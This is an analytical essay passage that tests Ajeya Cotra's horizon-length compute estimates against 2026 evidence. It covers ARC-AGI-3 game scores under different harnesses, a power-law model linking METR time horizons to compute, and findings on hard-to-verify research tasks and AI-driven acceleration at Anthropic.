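Cotra's video-game estimate allows a more specific test. She calculated that, assuming a one-hour horizon, it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that learns a new game as quickly as a person. In 2022 she said it would be evidence of efficient meta-learning if a model trained on various video games could then play a new one decently after a few hours of experience.

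The closest thing to this in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that require agents to "adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments" (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games and determines what the model can remember.

| Model | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | OpenAI's own, compared with the official harness | About three times the official score |
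| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run on this harness cost $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing developers, but the higher score is relevant to whether any model can learn games this way.

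OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol result to two changes that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. The model's training was the same in both cases, so at least some failures that look like the result of too little training on long tasks happen because the model loses track of what it has already done and seen.

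Astra's scores are strong evidence that a model can learn some unfamiliar games efficiently. They fit Cotra's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, since developers could by then train a model with that much compute, about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. But they don't confirm the number or the one-hour horizon behind it. Astra could have got the same scores mostly from training on text and short tasks, in which case an hour was far too long, or from training on a huge number of games, in which case an hour could be about right.

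The games are also easier to learn from than much of what people do. Live Science notes that they are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and a player can learn that result by trying the action once. People learning to manage others or choose research projects don't get such clear feedback, and Cotra's argument for long horizons was mainly about skills like these.

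### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate METR's measure to compute without using horizon length at all. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function. In the second equation, progress in algorithms depends on E, the compute that developers spend on experiments, and on β, which controls how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

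Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments also take fixed shares of total compute, then F has to be a power law:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ.

The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, because slower growth in compute slows progress in algorithms too.

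Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used different amounts of compute but nearly the same algorithms. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families, most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the line shows signs of flattening at the top.

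OpenAI's own spending projections show growth slowing after about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts a time horizon of one month at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Their figures also imply that γ is roughly one half. Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, and they estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold longer time horizon took about 100 times as much effective compute. Cotra's formula gives only ten times as much compute if horizon length alone increases tenfold. But larger models and more data also lengthened time horizons, so the hundredfold figure doesn't measure her multiplier.

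The model's weakest assumption is that only compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out AI speeding up AI research by doing researchers' work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports evidence against this from 2026. An 11-week METR investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Experimental compute might also have grown faster, but if METR is right about the cause, a slowdown in compute would delay long time horizons by less than the model predicts.

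### Work that is hard to check

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that performance on long software tasks is not good evidence about transformative work, because METR's original suite consisted entirely of precisely specified tasks that a program could check. Developers can train on tasks with the same kind of check, so models should be unusually good at them. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like.

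Some data from real work support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI released on its internal research tasks. The tasks models could complete were much shorter than the trend suggests, and at 80 per cent reliability their length grew far more slowly between June and October.

METR has started to test such work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November with a focus on AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded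 philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

We would expect these results if feedback limits what models learn. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when a researcher picks a new direction. But the results don't separate the effects of vagueness from those of delay. Grading an argument is quick, for example, but no program can verify that the grade is right. Cotra's definition of the effective horizon covers both problems.

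Models with these weaknesses could still meet Cotra's 2022 standard for transformative AI, which requires only that they automate enough machine-learning research to speed up AI progress manyfold. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is less than twofold, and people still direct the research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Cotra's reaction to the report, which was that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If the acceleration continues to grow while models remain poor at judging research, the skills that seemed to need the longest horizons in 2020 weren't necessary for transformative AI. Her original argument for long horizons will look much stronger if the acceleration stalls because people still have to choose what to work on.
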